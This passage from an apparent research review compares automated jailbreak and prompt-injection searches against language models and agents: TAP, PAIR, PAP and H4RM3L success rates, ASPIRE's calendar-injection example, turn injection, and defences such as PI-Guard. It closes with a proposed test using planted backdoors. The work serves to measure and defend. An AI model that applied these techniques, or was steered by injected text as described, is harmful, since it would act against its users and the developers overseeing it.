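Franco's study is closer to a controlled comparison because it used several attacks on the same models, with the same panel of judges. The attack models had no safety training to make them refuse, and they saw only the targets' text replies. H4RM3L here means six fixed ways of disguising a request, including Base64, ciphers and a Wikipedia-style frame. The table gives confirmed jailbreaks as a share of attempts.

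| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% (667 of 7,826) | 5.02% (393 of 7,826) | 8.75% (685 of 7,826) |
| PAIR | 7.66% (333 of 4,346) | 4.70% (177 of 3,766) | Not run |
| PAP | 3.00% (235 of 7,826) | 0.42% (33 of 7,826) | 7.63% (597 of 7,826) |
| H4RM3L | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) | Not run |

When adaptive search succeeded, it usually took only one or two rewrites. The table exaggerates its lead over the fixed disguises, since H4RM3L made six separate attempts at each of the 7,826 requests while TAP's entire search counts as one attempt. Even if all 80 of H4RM3L's successes against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, it succeeded on only 1.0% of the requests, about an eighth of TAP's rate.

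Franco applied six old, ready-made chains of transformations without any search, whereas the original H4RM3L system searched for new chains and kept the ones that worked. The poor result therefore doesn't show that component searches are weak. PAP also works from a list, of persuasion strategies, but a language model writes the message. Against Fable 5.1, it came within about one percentage point of TAP without seeing any replies. A list can therefore do much better when the renderer writes fluent text instead of applying a fixed transformation.

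Fable 5.1's poor result against PAP may partly reflect a stronger attacker. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, using a newer language model to write the attacks. PAP gets no feedback, so its success depends heavily on how well the attacks are written. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, because both were tested with the same attack model.

TAP succeeded less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8 mostly because Fable 5 often gave no reply. It replied to only 56.1% of TAP's attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0%. When Franco counted only the prompts that a model answered, TAP succeeded at nearly the same rate against both, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. By the same count, PAP succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 did resist persuasion better.

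The totals can't show how many different requests these attacks succeeded on. Franco counts 1,282 harmful completions from Fable 5.1, which is TAP's 685 plus PAP's 597. Together, the attacks succeeded on anywhere from 685 requests (8.8%), if PAP worked only where TAP did, to 1,282 (16.4%), if they had no successes in common. The difference could matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to train against one attack or both.

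There is some evidence that the best attack depends on the subject of the request. TAP beat PAIR overall on Opus 4.8, but on cybersecurity requests PAIR succeeded 18.5% of the time and TAP 11.4%. PAIR's 4,346 attempts can't have covered all 7,826 requests, so the two rates may come from different requests. If they come from the same ones, PAIR succeeded where TAP failed on at least 7.1% of all the cybersecurity requests, and a tester who used only TAP would have missed these.

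### More successes, fewer vulnerabilities

A search can raise its success rate by repeating what already works. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe a system that counts distinct vulnerabilities as well as successes. Its basic candidate is a triple

$$z = (C, M, E),$$

where $C$ is the harmful consequence, $M$ is the method of injection and $E$ is the place where the injection appears. For example, ASPIRE might try to make an agent send an unauthorized email by putting a fake action item in a calendar. A separate step then writes the injection and a harmless user request that leads the agent to read the calendar. This makes ASPIRE a component search, although its list of methods can grow to suit the target.

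ASPIRE keeps a map of the routes by which injected text might reach the agent's actions, and updates it after each test. One part of the system, Explore, looks for new consequences, places and routes. Another, Exploit, repeats confirmed vulnerabilities, repairs attempts that partly worked and tries successful methods in new places.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, Exploit alone had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while Explore alone had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. Explore therefore found at least 57 vulnerabilities that Exploit missed.

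Part of this comes from how ASPIRE measures success. Its success rate is the share of tests that succeed, whereas AutoPI's is the share of scenarios that it breaks at least once. A search that found one vulnerability and repeated it successfully for the rest of its budget would score close to 100% by ASPIRE's measure. If Exploit and Explore ran the same number of tests, Exploit had almost four times as many successes per unique vulnerability.

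Counting vulnerabilities can overstate the variety of attacks, because one method that works in five places with the same consequence counts as five vulnerabilities. Explore's 81 vulnerabilities therefore don't represent 81 different methods. Exploit's repeated successes are also useful, because a developer needs to know whether a failure happens reliably.

Success rate and the number of unique vulnerabilities found can rank defences differently. Damianakis and Psounis report that PI-Guard, a filter for injected text, lowered ASPIRE's success rate more than MELON or Spotlighting did. But PI-Guard removed only 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities, compared with 18.8% for MELON and 7.3% for Spotlighting. None of the three defences reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once.

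He, Mitra and colleagues also compared ASPIRE with a free-form attacker, a general-purpose agent that tests and revises attacks without the map. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the representation because, as they note, the baselines only change the injection for a fixed user task, while ASPIRE also writes the user's request. ASPIRE can therefore produce situations that a baseline can't, and its wider coverage may come from this extra control as well as from a better search.

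### One technique against all of them

A search with fewer options can also find more failures. In the clearest example, an attacker confined to turn injection did better against Gemini 3.8 Flash than a general attacker did. Damianakis and Psounis credit this test to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

At 150 attempts per scenario, the general attacker broke 40% of the scenarios and the restricted one broke 64%. Since the scenarios were the same, the restricted attacker broke at least 24% of them that the general attacker missed. Both attackers may have broken as few as 4% of the same scenarios, in which case together they broke every scenario.

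If the restriction only removed candidates, those extra failures were practical misses for the general attacker. Suppose a scenario is vulnerable only to turn injection, and each attempt with that technique has a 1% chance of working. An attacker who uses it for all 150 attempts succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 78\%.$$

A general attacker that uses turn injection a tenth of the time makes 15 such attempts and succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 14\%$. It would need 1,500 attempts in total to match the restricted attacker. A good search would use turn injection more often after detecting that it was promising, but a plain refusal may not contain enough information to detect this.

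The restriction may also have done more than change which attacks the search could reach. An attacker that has to use turn injection probably receives a description of the technique, perhaps with examples, which could improve the attacks it writes. A fairer test would give the general attacker the same description without requiring it to use the technique. If it then matched the restricted attacker's result, its earlier shortfall came from not knowing the technique rather than from trying it too rarely.

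Choosing the technique after seeing the results would make restriction look better than it is. If a tester runs 10 restricted attackers and reports only the most successful, the real budget is 10 times what that attacker used. An attacker restricted to a technique that the target resists may find nothing. Restriction helps when the tester has reason to suspect a particular weakness, or has enough compute to try several techniques separately.

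### A test of all four representations

None of these comparisons runs component, free-form, token and activation searches on the same model with the same requests, judge and compute. Damianakis and Psounis deliberately leave out token optimizers. Franco tests closed models, whose gradients and activations are unavailable to outside testers. The attacks in the *MIXAT* table cover the three text-based representations, but activation search is used only to train the models. Schwinn and colleagues compared an embedding attack with text attacks, but the embedding attack succeeded on every request for every model. Its successes therefore include all those of the text attacks, so the overlap gives no information about what the text attacks missed.

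A better experiment would use an open-weight model with several planted backdoors. The testers would know the triggers, but the people running the searches wouldn't. One backdoor could respond to a listed technique, such as a fictional frame, another to an ordinary phrase that appears on no list, a third to 20 random tokens, and a fourth to a digital signature.

Each search would get the same amount of GPU time, including any training. The testers would run each search several times and publish the result for every backdoor, so that others could calculate the overlap between searches. Because the testers would know the triggers, they could also classify each miss as a structural, practical or scoring failure.

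The activation search would need one score for whether it produced the planted behaviour and another for whether anyone could turn its perturbation into text that did the same. The testers should also run the search on a copy of the model without the backdoors. If it produces the same behaviour there, it has forced the model to misbehave without finding a backdoor.
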